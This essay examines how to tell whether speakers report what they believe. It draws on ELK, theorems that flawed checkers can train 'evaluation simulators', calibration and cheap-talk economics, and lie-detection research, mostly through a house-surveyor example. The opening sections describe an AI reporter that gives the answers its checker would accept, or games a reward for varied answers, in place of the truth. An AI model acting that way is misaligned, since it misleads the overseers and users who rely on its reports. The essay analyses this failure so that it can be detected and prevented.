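Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one proposal for favouring the direct translator, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator uses only the predicted video from that state, so it should score lower. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal without revealing where the diamond was.

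### When correct answers and believed answers coincide

Friedl and colleagues model this problem mathematically. They represent the world as a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables affect which others, and add the agent's answer and the score it receives. They use one such model for how the world works, which determines the correct answer, and another for how the agent believes it works, which determines the agent's best guess. They count that best guess as the agent's honest answer.

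These two answers can differ because the agent lacks information or because its model is wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they mislead him, he sincerely makes a wrong call, but nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks they took bribes, so he ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal. He is also sincere, although he had all the information he needed.

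Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of mistake. The agent's observations must leave only one possible answer, and the agent must be capable enough that its score stays close to the best possible however circumstances change. Its best guesses are then always correct. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's earlier result that such an agent must have a nearly accurate model of what causes what. A perfectly accurate model would give the right answer a probability of 1. A model close enough to it must give that answer a probability above one half, so no other answer can seem more likely to the agent.

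Friedl and colleagues accept that developers would give an agent the right incentive to be truthful by rewarding correct answers if the checker were faultless, even when the agent's best guesses are sometimes wrong. If a perfect video review marks all the first referee's decisions after the match, he does best by always calling what he thinks most likely.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Checkers are rarely faultless, and some of their mistakes are predictable. Suppose the inspector always takes old water stains for rot. A surveyor who has noticed this knows that he will mark her down if she reports that a stained but dry roof is sound. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes "learnable" if the agent's best guess about the checker's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Since the agent scores 1 for matching the verdict and 0 otherwise, it does best in those cases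 by giving the verdict it expects. They conclude in Theorem 5.1 that if the checker makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent with the best possible score is an "evaluation simulator", which answers as the checker would.

With such a checker, the untruthful surveyor can even have the better record. If one open roof in twenty has old stains over dry timber, the inspector will mark correct only 95 per cent of the reports from a surveyor who says what she believes and never misjudges a roof. He will mark correct every report from a surveyor who perfectly predicts what he will accept and reports that. A buyer who chose by marks alone would hire the wrong one. Random mistakes by the inspector need not have this effect, because nobody can predict them, and a surveyor may still match him most often by saying what she thinks.

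Theorem 5.2 covers a checker who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other cases. The proof compares an agent whose goal is to give the correct answer with one whose goal is to give the checker's answer. During training the two answers are the same, so either agent can get a perfect score. In a case outside training that the checker would get wrong, the second agent gives the wrong answer too. If the training method does not favor one agent with a perfect score over another, it may produce the second agent.

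For example, suppose developers train an agent to say whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all her labels are right, and the agent gets a perfect score. It could have got that score by learning to recognise correct code or by learning to predict her labels. When it later examines code with faults too subtle for her to notice, it will report the faults if it learned to recognise correct code, but pass the code if it learned to predict her labels.

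### "May" is not "will"

These theorems rest on strong assumptions. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answer affects its score only directly, not by changing something else that affects the score. But advice often has indirect effects. For example, a surveyor who frightens off a buyer may never learn whether he would have been happy with the house. And no real surveyor or AI system performs as well as possible in all circumstances.

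Theorem 5.2 depends most on the assumption that the training method is indifferent, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce either agent. Given this assumption, it is unsurprising that training may produce the wrong one. They omit the condition from their abstract, where they state the result for any training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour. The proof shows that perfect marks cannot rule out an evaluation simulator. It gives no probability that training will produce one, and a real method might strongly favour the truthful agent, perhaps because its way of answering is simpler to learn. Christiano and colleagues also thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, although they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

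The buyer's even odds were therefore also an assumption. If he had been more than about 71 per cent sure beforehand that he was hiring the believer, he could have signed after hearing "sound". The theorem does not determine whether he should have been that sure.

Experiments with AI models give some reason for doubt. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting correct answers to questions that people cannot check. Some methods train a model on easy questions, and others use no labels at all. Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy. For example, the datasets often had no feature that stood out more than whether a statement was true, and contained only questions that the model could answer definitely. On new datasets without these advantages, no method did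 reliably well, and combining methods helped only partly. These results show that training can generalise badly, but a wrong answer does not reveal whether the model was imitating a checker, following some other pattern or unable to do better.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it which kind it faces. Once the model is in use, its developers would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Similarly, the surveyors' firm could train a surveyor under several inspectors, some of whom could see more than others, then ask her for the report that an inspector who saw everything would accept. A checker-pleaser who understood the request would have to report what she thought. But no inspector in her training saw everything, so her record could not show how she would respond to that request.

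### A forecaster who knows nothing

A forecaster who states probabilities can build up an excellent record by one common measure, calibration, without knowing anything about her subject. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she says 70 per cent, on about 20 per cent of the days when she says 20 per cent, and so on. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can get as close to this as she likes in the long run, whatever the weather does.

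She has to randomise because an opponent could otherwise defeat her. As *U-Calibration* (2023) points out, an opponent who knew her rule could make the day dry whenever she forecast 50 per cent or more, and wet whenever she forecast less. He cannot do this if he has to choose the weather before she makes her random choice.

One way to randomise is to forecast in steps of ten points and count how often it rains after each forecast. A forecast of 0 per cent can only turn out too low, and a forecast of 100 per cent can only turn out too high. So unless one of her forecasts has no error so far, in which case she uses it again, there must be two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. For example, it may have rained on more than 40 per cent of her "40 per cent" days but on fewer than 50 per cent of her "50 per cent" days. She picks one of these two forecasts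 at random. Rain then makes her record worse if she picked 40 and better if she picked 50, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whatever the weather, so her total error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts and she ends up close to calibrated. Finer steps bring her closer still.

In *Calibration*, a survey of later work, Foster and Vohra (2011) prove a version of the result by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If he had to announce his strategy first, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and forecast that, rounded to the nearest step. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that she can do just as well by choosing a random strategy before she knows his. So some random strategy keeps her calibrated against any weather.

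Such a forecaster is an indifferent speaker, because her numbers come from a count and a random draw, not from any belief about tomorrow. But she could not deceive the buyer in quite the same way if he asked her to say simply whether each roof was sound or rotten. If half the roofs were rotten and she knew nothing about them, half her reports would be wrong however she randomised.

Calibration also leaves out much of what makes a forecaster useful. In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry day, while the other always says 50 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0,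 so lower is better. It is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" score, which measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart conclude that we should use the whole Brier score to look for expertise.

Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that someone who takes calibrated forecasts at face value could not have done better in the long run by responding to each forecast in some other fixed way. If half the roofs are sound and a surveyor always says "50 per cent", the buyer is right to walk away every time, but he gains nothing. A surveyor who knew which roofs were sound would have been worth 0.50 per house to him.

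A speaker who knows the truth can also conceal it and still have a calibrated record. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies experts who have to pass a calibration test but choose their forecasts to influence what a listener does. Suppose a surveyor knows which 60 of 120 roofs are sound. She says "80 per cent" for those 60 and for 15 of the rotten ones, and "0 per cent" for the other 45. Of the roofs she rates at 80 per cent, 80 per cent are sound, so she is perfectly calibrated, although she never thought any roof was 80 per cent likely to be sound. A buyer who signs whenever she says "80 per cent" gains 15 units over the 120 houses. He would have gained 60 if she had told him what she believed.

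### Better tests

Because calibration is such a weak test, researchers have looked for one that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that no test can do this if it reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it with high probability whatever happens. Foster and Vohra add in their survey that keeping the test secret does not help, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test, so she can prepare for the mixture.

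Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that she cannot pass in this way, but the tester has to know her whole method of forecasting, including what she would have said if the weather had been different. If the tester uses only the forecasts she actually made and must reject a bad forecaster in a finite time, she can again find a way to pass. The buyer needs similar information about his surveyor. He knows what she said about open roofs, but not what she would say about a rotten one if the inspector could not see the rot.

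A tester can also do better if he already knows something about the process. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers cases where the order of the outcomes does not matter, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. The tester can then separate informed from uninformed experts, but only with an infinite record. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) finds that an expert who may announce any opinion can pass every test that rarely rejects the truth, though it gives conditions under which a tester can discredit him.

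Comparing forecasters also helps. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Al-Najjar and Weinstein devised a test that can identify the informed expert in a pair within a fixed time, if one of them is informed. If neither is, both can pass such a test. Another protection is Fortnow and Vohra's quick test, which an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, and that probably takes far too much computing. So some of the impossibility results assume an ignorant forecaster with much more computing power than the tester, and a buyer need not worry much about such a forecaster.

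### Are records all we have?

A sceptic might reply that these doubts would undermine every prediction, since we only have past cases to go on and some strange hypothesis will always fit them. Foster and Vohra mention the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", which describes things observed to be green before a certain time, or blue after it. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, yet we expect the next one to be green. Why should the buyer worry about a checker-pleaser if he does not worry about grue emeralds?

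The buyer should worry that the surveyor may be writing to please the inspector, because the firm rewards surveyors for reports that the inspector accepts, and people often learn to do what earns a reward. By contrast, we know of nothing that would turn emeralds blue on a particular date. The record of marks fits a truthful surveyor and one who writes to please the inspector equally well, but past experience of how people respond to incentives can still give the buyer good reasons to think one more likely than the other.

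He can also look for more useful past cases, in which the firm opened up a boarded roof after a surveyor had reported on it, without warning her beforehand. If the roof was sound, the firm learns almost nothing about her, because both surveyors would probably have said so. If the roof was rotten and she said "rotten", she cannot be the checker-pleaser. If she said "sound", the odds that she is the checker-pleaser go up by a factor of 20, since the believer makes that mistake only one time in twenty. The firm can therefore learn more from a single rotten roof behind boarding than from ten thousand marks on open roofs. But if the surveyors learn that the firm sometimes removes boarding, the checker-pleaser may start to report hidden rot where she expects a check, and the firm will need other evidence.

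The sceptic has a better point about competence. The believer might also do worse on boarded roofs, because she cannot see the rafters either. If she were right about only 60 per cent of them, the buyer would have a 55 per cent chance of a correct report if he did not know which surveyor he had, and only a 60 per cent chance if he knew he had the believer. He should not sign in either case. AI models have the same problem. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that models trained on easier questions did not consistently do well on harder ones, and that results got worse as the gap in difficulty grew. Models trained on the hardest questions sometimes did worse on easy ones. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem in Theorem 4.1 by assuming an agent that performs well in all circumstances.

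So the buyer needs evidence both that his surveyor can judge boarded roofs and that she says what she thinks. If she is truthful, though, he can ask her how sure she is. A truthful surveyor who knows how much the boarding hides will tell him she is only 60 per cent sure, and he can pay someone to take the boarding down before he signs. A surveyor who aims to please the inspector will state whatever confidence she thinks the inspector would accept.

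## Speakers with something to gain

A surveyor paid by the seller has a stake in what the buyer does, unlike one who writes for the inspector. If the seller's surveyor always passed one rotten roof in five as sound, a buyer who knew that rate could allow for it. But a speaker who wants something from a listener also thinks about how he will interpret her words, and if he allows for exaggeration, she can exaggerate more. Economists therefore study both sides together, looking for an equilibrium, which is a rule for speaking and a rule for responding such that neither person could do better by changing only their own rule.

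### How much a biased speaker can convey

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A speaker knows something that a listener does not. She sends him a message, and he then does something that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because she can say anything without penalty and he cannot check it.

Suppose a roof's condition can be anything from 0 (ruined) to 1 (as new), with every value equally likely. The buyer makes an offer on the same scale and wants it to match the condition, so his loss is the square of the difference. The surveyor wants him to offer 0.1 more than the condition justifies, perhaps because the seller sends her work but a buyer who overpaid badly would complain. Her loss is the square of the difference between his offer and the one she prefers.

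The buyer cannot take an exact figure from her at face value. If he did, she would report 0.5 for a roof in condition 0.4. If he subtracted 0.1 to allow for this, she would report 0.6. She always wants to add 0.1 more than he subtracts.

A vaguer report can work. Suppose she says only "poor" or "good", and the line between them is at *x*. When he hears "poor", he offers the average condition of roofs below the line, which is *x*/2. When he hears "good", he offers (1 + *x*)/2. If the roof is exactly on the line, she must be equally happy with either offer, or she would want to draw the line somewhere else. Her preferred offer for that roof, *x* + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between his two offers:

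*x* + 0.1 = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2]

This gives *x* = 0.3, so he offers 0.15 when she says "poor" and 0.65 when she says "good". "Good" has to cover most of the scale, because if it covered only the best roofs, he would offer so much that she would want to use the word for worse ones too.

She cannot add a third word. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) shows that, in this version of the model, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 when the bias is 0.1. The second and third intervals would then be more than 0.4 and 0.8 long, a total of more than 1.2 on a scale that is only 1 long. She could use three words if the bias were below about 0.083, but not even two if it were 0.25 or more.

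Crawford and Sobel proved that under more general assumptions, too, the speaker in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

The two words help both of them. Without a report, the buyer would always offer 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. With her report, he loses 0.031, and her average loss falls from 0.093 to 0.041. If she could commit to reporting the exact condition, and he knew she had, he would lose nothing and she would lose only 0.01. Both would therefore gain from an arrangement that made it in her interest to report truthfully, even though she is tempted to exaggerate about each roof.

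An agent who earns a commission only if the buyer signs wants him to sign whatever the roof is like. She would call every roof sound, so he should ignore her. Yet even she may be credible when she compares two houses. Wolitzky gives an example from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The value to him of each good, and of keeping his money, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If she says nothing useful, he buys with probability one half. If she tells him which good is better, he expects it to be worth two thirds and buys with probability two thirds. She gains nothing by naming the worse one, but she also loses nothing, so Wolitzky warns that a small private preference, such as a slightly higher commission on one good, might decide what she says.

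### False reports that mislead nobody

These models do not require anyone to be truthful. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) remarks that the speaker could use the names of football teams as messages. The surveyor could say "Everton" for roofs below 0.3 and "Liverpool" for the rest, and a buyer who knew her code would make the same offers.

She could also use ordinary figures. Suppose she reports "0.95" for every roof above 0.3. Her report is almost always false, and she knows it, but a buyer who knows her habit will offer 0.65. A second surveyor who says "somewhere between 0.3 and 1" of the same roofs is always truthful and tells him exactly as much as the first. A buyer who understands both has no reason to prefer either for this purchase, but a newcomer who takes the first surveyor at her word will offer 0.95.

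Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* distinguishes lying from deception. Whether a speaker lies depends on the accepted meaning of her words, while whether she deceives depends on how her audience interprets them, so she can do either without the other. The surveyor who reports "0.95" lies to all her clients but deceives only those who, like the newcomer, do not know her habit.

### When lying has a cost

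Most people lose something by lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying accounts and a dislike of lying. He extends Crawford and Sobel's model with a loss to the speaker that grows ever faster as her claim moves away from the truth.

For example, suppose that a surveyor who overstates a roof's condition incurs a penalty equal to the square of the overstatement. The buyer expects her to overstate by 0.1, so he subtracts 0.1 from her figure. She inspects a roof in condition 0.5 and wants him to offer 0.6.

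| She reports | He offers | Her loss from his offer | Her cost of lying | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

She does best by overstating the roof's condition by 0.1, as he expected. He therefore learns its exact condition from a figure she knows to be false.

The same calculation works for most roofs, though she exaggerates less about the very worst. It fails near the top of the scale, because she cannot report more than 1. In the kind of equilibrium Kartik concentrates on, she claims 1 for every roof above about 0.86, and when she does, the buyer offers about 0.93. Even so, his average loss is less than a hundredth of what it was when lying was free. Her reports approach the truth as the cost of lying rises. With a lower cost, she claims 1 for more roofs, and the model comes to resemble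 cheap talk.

In such a market a truthful surveyor can mislead. If a truthful newcomer rates a roof in condition 0.5 as "0.5", a buyer who is used to exaggeration will offer 0.4. Her truthfulness helps him only if he knows about it. Kartik's own example is a stock analyst who tends to recommend a company's shares too warmly when her firm has an underwriting relationship with it. In his model, she exaggerates less if her pay depends more on accuracy.

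Kartik shows that credulous listeners can also restrain a speaker. If some listeners take everything she says literally, a wild exaggeration would push them further than she wants them to go, so their presence discourages her from lying much as a penalty would.

The buyer could instead let the surveyor set the offer. In the original example she would set it 0.1 too high, so he would lose 0.01 instead of the 0.031 he loses by listening to her. Kartik cites Dessein's result that a decision-maker should hand over the decision unless the conflict of interest is large. But Kartik finds that once lying is costly enough, listening can be better whatever the size of the conflict. With the lying costs in the table, the buyer would lose far less than 0.01 by listening and subtracting.

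### An enemy with a good record

A lie may also hurt the speaker later, if a client discovers it and takes his business elsewhere. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a listener deciding whether to trust a speaker whose motives he does not know. She may be a friend, who wants what he wants, or an enemy, who gains when he goes wrong. She can become credible by consistently giving him accurate and valuable information. An enemy may therefore do the same until she can gain more by using his trust to deceive him.

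Suppose the buyer invests in property, starting with garages and hoping to buy a block of flats later. An enemy, who secretly works for a rival, would earn 1 by misleading him about a garage and 20 by misleading him about the flats. If she lies about a garage, he will find out and stop asking her for advice. So she should tell him the truth about it if there is more than one chance in twenty that he will later ask her about the flats. When he does ask about them, she lies, because she no longer gains anything by keeping his trust.

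Her reports on the garages were truthful as well as correct, and he was right to act on them. But a friend and an enemy would both have made those reports, so he cannot use them to judge which she is. If he thought at the start that one surveyor in ten was an enemy, he should still think there is a one in ten chance that she is one after fifty garages. Suppose that friends are never mistaken, and that enemies always say the opposite of the truth about flats. If half of such roofs are sound, a report of "sound" is then 90 per cent likely to be correct. That would be enough at the stakes he faced with his house, where he needed 75 per cent. If one surveyor in three were an enemy, the figure would be only 67 per cent, and he should not buy on her word.

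The investor could learn more by raising the stakes gradually. If half of all enemies would lie about a medium-sized job, a correct report on one doubles the odds that he is dealing with a friend, from 9:1 to 18:1. Starting with small jobs and then jumping to a large one limits his early losses, but it also gives an enemy a good reason to wait for the large job before lying.

Sobel also concludes that the prospect of future business can hold people to a long-term arrangement without a binding contract. It works less well when one job is worth more than all the business that could follow it.

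### Learning how much to trust a liar

Someone who judges a speaker only by counting her correct statements is poorly protected against such an enemy. The player in the coin game described by Trpin and colleagues counts in this way. Her trust in the magician is the number of his correct predictions plus one, divided by the number of all his predictions plus two. After a hundred correct predictions, it is 99 per cent. Trpin and colleagues acknowledge that a liar could build up trust with statements the player can check, and that she would still believe him when he then lied about things she cannot check.

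Their simulations show that counting can also fail against a liar who never tries to build trust. They varied how sure the magician was that his predictions were false and how often he lied, and ran each version 1,000 times, with 500 tosses per game. They then measured how far the player's probabilities for the eleven coins were from the truth.

The magician did the most harm when he was about 60 to 90 per cent sure that his prediction was false. The player soon learned to reverse an outright liar's predictions, and she ignored a magician who was close to guessing.

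Medium lies are worse because she counts each repeated prediction as fresh evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and the magician always predicts tails. He is correct one time in five, so her trust settles near 0.2, and she comes to treat "tails" as a sign that the coin favours heads. That would be sensible to conclude once, but she does so again before every toss. By her formula, he is 1.09 times as likely to say "tails" if the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time as if it does so 80 per cent of the time. The tosses favour the right coin, but only by a factor of about 1.05 each on average, so the longer they play, the surer she becomes of the wrong coin. A player who knew the magician's rule would learn from his first prediction which side the coin favoured and ignore the later ones.

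Players who ignored the magician were usually the most accurate. When he lied in the simplest way, by naming the less likely side, in 19 per cent of cases the players who listened never gave the right coin even a 50 per cent probability. That did not happen to players who ignored him. But in more than 70 per cent of cases, listening led players to the right coin sooner. If he lied only about 60 per cent of the time, the listeners' trust in him stayed close to one half, and he did little harm.

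Trpin and colleagues also tested players who trusted the magician blindly for the first 5 to 50 rounds, since people tend to believe one another by default. Medium lies still did the most harm. Surprisingly, the more credulous players usually suffered less than the suspicious ones. They began with a badly wrong view of the coin, and as they grew suspicious, their view moved past the right answer to another wrong one, so they were close to right for part of the game.

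Surveyor B's reports became less useful as she became less truthful, but a buyer who knew how truthful she was could never do worse by listening to her than by ignoring her. A listener who has to estimate a speaker's truthfulness can do worse. The player at least sees the result of each toss immediately, whereas a buyer may not discover rot until years after the report.

### Truthful but selective

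Even a buyer who could be certain that a seller never lied would have to consider her motives, because she may choose which truths to tell. Suppose she offers him a waterproof roof coating that passes each test with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.5 if it is bad. She tells him, truthfully, that it has passed five tests.

If she ran only five tests and would have reported the results whatever they were, each pass is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely for a good coating as for a bad one, so the likelihood ratio of five passes is 1.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 10.5. But suppose she ran ten tests and says "it passed five" whenever at least five of them were passes. A good coating passes at least five tests 99.4 per cent of the time and a bad one 62.3 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. If she ran ten tests and always reports every pass, then a report of five passes means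 the other five tests failed, which is evidence that the coating is bad.

| What lies behind "it passed five tests" | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coating is good, from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She ran five tests and reports every result | 10.5 | 0.91 |
| She ran ten and says this if at least five were passes | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| She ran ten and reports every pass | 0.11 | 0.10 |

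Her statement is correct in all three cases, and she believes it. Suppose the buyer would gain 1 from a good coating and lose 3 from a bad one, as with the house. If he assumes she ran only five tests, he will buy and expect to gain 0.65. But if she was following the second rule, he should expect to lose 0.54.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, makes the same point in his essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). Suppose a coin is biased to land either heads two times in three or tails two times in three, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reports all the heads and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16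 to 1 that it favours tails. Yudkowsky concludes that the right answer depends on how the speaker came to say those words.

When an advocate mentions a true fact that supports her side, a rational listener learns both the fact and that she chose to mention it. He should ask how likely she would have been to find something equally good to say if her side were wrong. If he considered only the facts themselves, it seems that she could persuade him of anything, provided she had enough to choose from.

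So knowing that the seller believes her statement does not help the buyer much. But her truthfulness becomes valuable if he asks a question such as "How many tests did you run, and how many did it fail?" A truthful seller then has to answer "ten" and "five", or refuse to answer.

### Can a sceptical buyer force her to tell everything?

Economists have an argument that she will tell him even if he does not ask. Kartik traces it to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, which assume that a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the buyer knows that the seller ran ten tests and has an unforgeable certificate for each pass. A seller with ten passes will show all ten certificates. Anyone who shows fewer must have nine at most, so a seller with nine will show all nine to avoid being mistaken for one with eight, and so on down. The buyer can assume that every result she leaves out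 was a failure, so she does best to show every pass. This puts him in the last row of the table, and he can rely on her wish to sell rather than on her goodwill.

The argument needs several conditions, and the one most likely to fail is that he knows what she could have shown him. Suppose half of all houses have sound roofs, and half of all owners have had a survey, regardless of the state of their roofs. An owner with a good survey shows it, and the others say nothing. A silent owner may have hidden a bad survey or may never have had one, so the probability that her roof is sound falls only to one third. He cannot tell owners who know their roofs are rotten from owners who have had no survey, so he also doubts the unsurveyed owners whose roofs are sound.

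The buyer also has to know what the speaker wants. If he cannot tell whether a surveyor is trying to sell him the house or scare him away from it, he does not know whether her missing photographs would show rot or dry timber. Proof must also be cheap for her to provide. If every certificate costs her a large fee, she may lack one only because she thought it was not worth the money. Finally, he has to conclude that whatever she leaves out would weaken her case. If he assumes that she forgot the other five tests, she has no reason to mention them.

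It also matters that she cannot lie. Kartik extends his model so that a speaker can be vague or silent without penalty but is penalised for lying. When her interests differ greatly from the listener's, she ends up revealing everything if the penalty is prohibitive and nothing if there is no penalty. Laws against false statements therefore help a sceptical buyer a lot, even if they do not require sellers to volunteer anything.

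A second informed speaker can sometimes substitute for such laws. Wolitzky describes an equilibrium in which a listener questions two experts and, if they disagree, does whatever both of them like least. For example, if two surveyors get paid only when the buyer signs, he can walk away whenever their reports differ, so neither can gain by lying alone. They could still gain by agreeing on a lie, and the listener may not always have a response that hurts both. Adding sources also does not always help when speakers choose what to disclose. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which each speaker reveals less because the listener has other speakers or better outside information, and he can end up worse off than with one speaker.

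## Finding out whether a speaker believes what she says

A perfect test of whether surveyor B believed her own report would be worth up to 0.26 units to the buyer, or £2,600 if a unit is £10,000. The methods available to him are all imperfect, and the most popular one is so weak that it should rarely change what he does.

### Watching the speaker

Most people start with the speaker's manner. Nicolson and Auchie write in *Assessing witness credibility and reliability* that people in the United States and across Europe expect liars to change the pitch of their voice, hesitate, look away, fidget and blink.

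*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They judged 61 per cent of the truthful statements and 53 per cent of the lies to be true.

A speaker is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely to seem truthful when she is truthful as when she is lying (0.61/0.53). B says what she thinks nine times in ten. If she seems truthful when she calls the roof sound, a buyer with average skill at detecting lies should be 91 per cent sure that she is truthful. If she seems to be lying, he should still be 88 per cent sure that she is truthful. His probability that the roof is sound is 83 per cent in the first case and 81 per cent in the second. He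 needs only 75 per cent to sign, so he should sign either way, and watching her doesn't help him decide. It could help only if his probability were already close to 75 per cent.

Bond and DePaulo point out that people's average ability to detect lies is a larger effect than about 60 per cent of those that social psychologists have measured by combining studies. But practice does not seem to improve it much. In later work described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, they found that experienced judges of deception did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individual score was about 75 per cent, no higher than the best score would have been if everyone had guessed.

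The figure of 54 per cent also depends on how many of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data and examines the effects of the usual practice of showing people half lies and half truths. If only one statement in ten were a lie, people with average skill would judge about 60 per cent of statements correctly, whereas someone who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time.

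*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) discusses one explanation for these poor results, that people have false ideas about how liars behave. Correcting those ideas might not help much, because researchers who examined 158 possible signs of lying found that most had no connection with it and the rest were generally weak. Nicolson and Auchie add that people look mainly at the face, which a liar can easily control. A raised voice is a somewhat better sign, but anger or excitement can also cause it, and an honest witness who fears that nobody believes her may show all the signs of a liar. In one Australian case, the court mistook a tremor caused by a witness's speech impediment for a sign of unease.

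A newer experiment had much the same result. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, asked 100 students to record two 30-second videos each. In one video, the student described a real story from the front page of the New York Times. For the other, the student saw a blank screen and could make up a story. Students could earn $10 for a video if a viewer believed it, and viewers could earn $5 for guessing correctly. The viewers believed 56 per cent of the true videos and 52 per cent of the false ones. The students had expected 67 and 51 per cent, so they greatly overestimated how well viewers would tell true stories from false ones.

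### What the listener already knows

The philosopher Joseph Shieber has used findings like these to argue that ordinary listeners do not monitor speakers effectively for truthfulness. Elizabeth Fricker replies in *Unreliable Testimony* that the experiments remove most of what listeners rely on. Outside the laboratory, a listener can consider whether this sort of person is usually truthful about this sort of subject, whether the speaker has lied before and, most importantly, whether she has a motive to lie now. He can also trust her statement less without calling her a liar. For the buyer, this means lowering the probability that she is truthful.

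Fricker also argues that a listener's skill at catching lies works better in some settings than in others. She imagines a teenager, Ella, whose friends rarely lie and blush when they do, so she usually catches them. Ella then moves to a city school full of practised liars, where the same skill no longer protects her. For the same reason, a poor score at judging strangers in short video clips does not show how well people judge their own families and colleagues.

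The buyer's arithmetic supports Fricker's view of the value of motives. Suppose he finds out that the seller is paying B, and that surveyors in this position say what they think only 70 per cent of the time. Her report is then correct with probability 0.66, so he should not buy. Watching her face could never have lowered his confidence in the report that much.

But he has learned only how often surveyors in B's position lie, not whether B is lying about this roof. The viewers in Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's experiment knew exactly what the students in the videos stood to gain, but this did not help them pick out the false videos, because each student had the same motive when lying as when telling the truth. Speakers can also hide their motives, like the enemy who gave the property investor good advice about garages. Fricker concludes that the experiments leave open whether listeners filter out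 most lies, and that the answer probably differs from one society or setting to another.

### Paying for the truth

The buyer could pay the surveyor in a way that makes truthfulness her best policy, instead of trying to catch her lying. Suppose he asks her for the probability that the roof is sound, and later has the boarding taken down to check. He then deducts an amount from her fee proportional to her Brier score for this forecast, which is the squared difference between her probability and the outcome (1 for a sound roof, 0 for a rotten one). Economists call this kind of payment a quadratic scoring rule.

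If she thinks the probability is *p* and reports *r*, her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. Here is what happens if she believes that the probability is 0.7:

| She reports | Loss if the roof is sound | Loss if it is rotten | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
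| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If he deducted the difference itself instead of its square, she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting her actual confidence of 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1, so she would do best to claim to be certain when she was not.

The rule also gives her a reason to inspect the roof properly. Her loss from being unsure is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 when *p* is 0.7. If another hour in the loft would make her 95 per cent sure one way or the other, that loss would fall to about 0.05.

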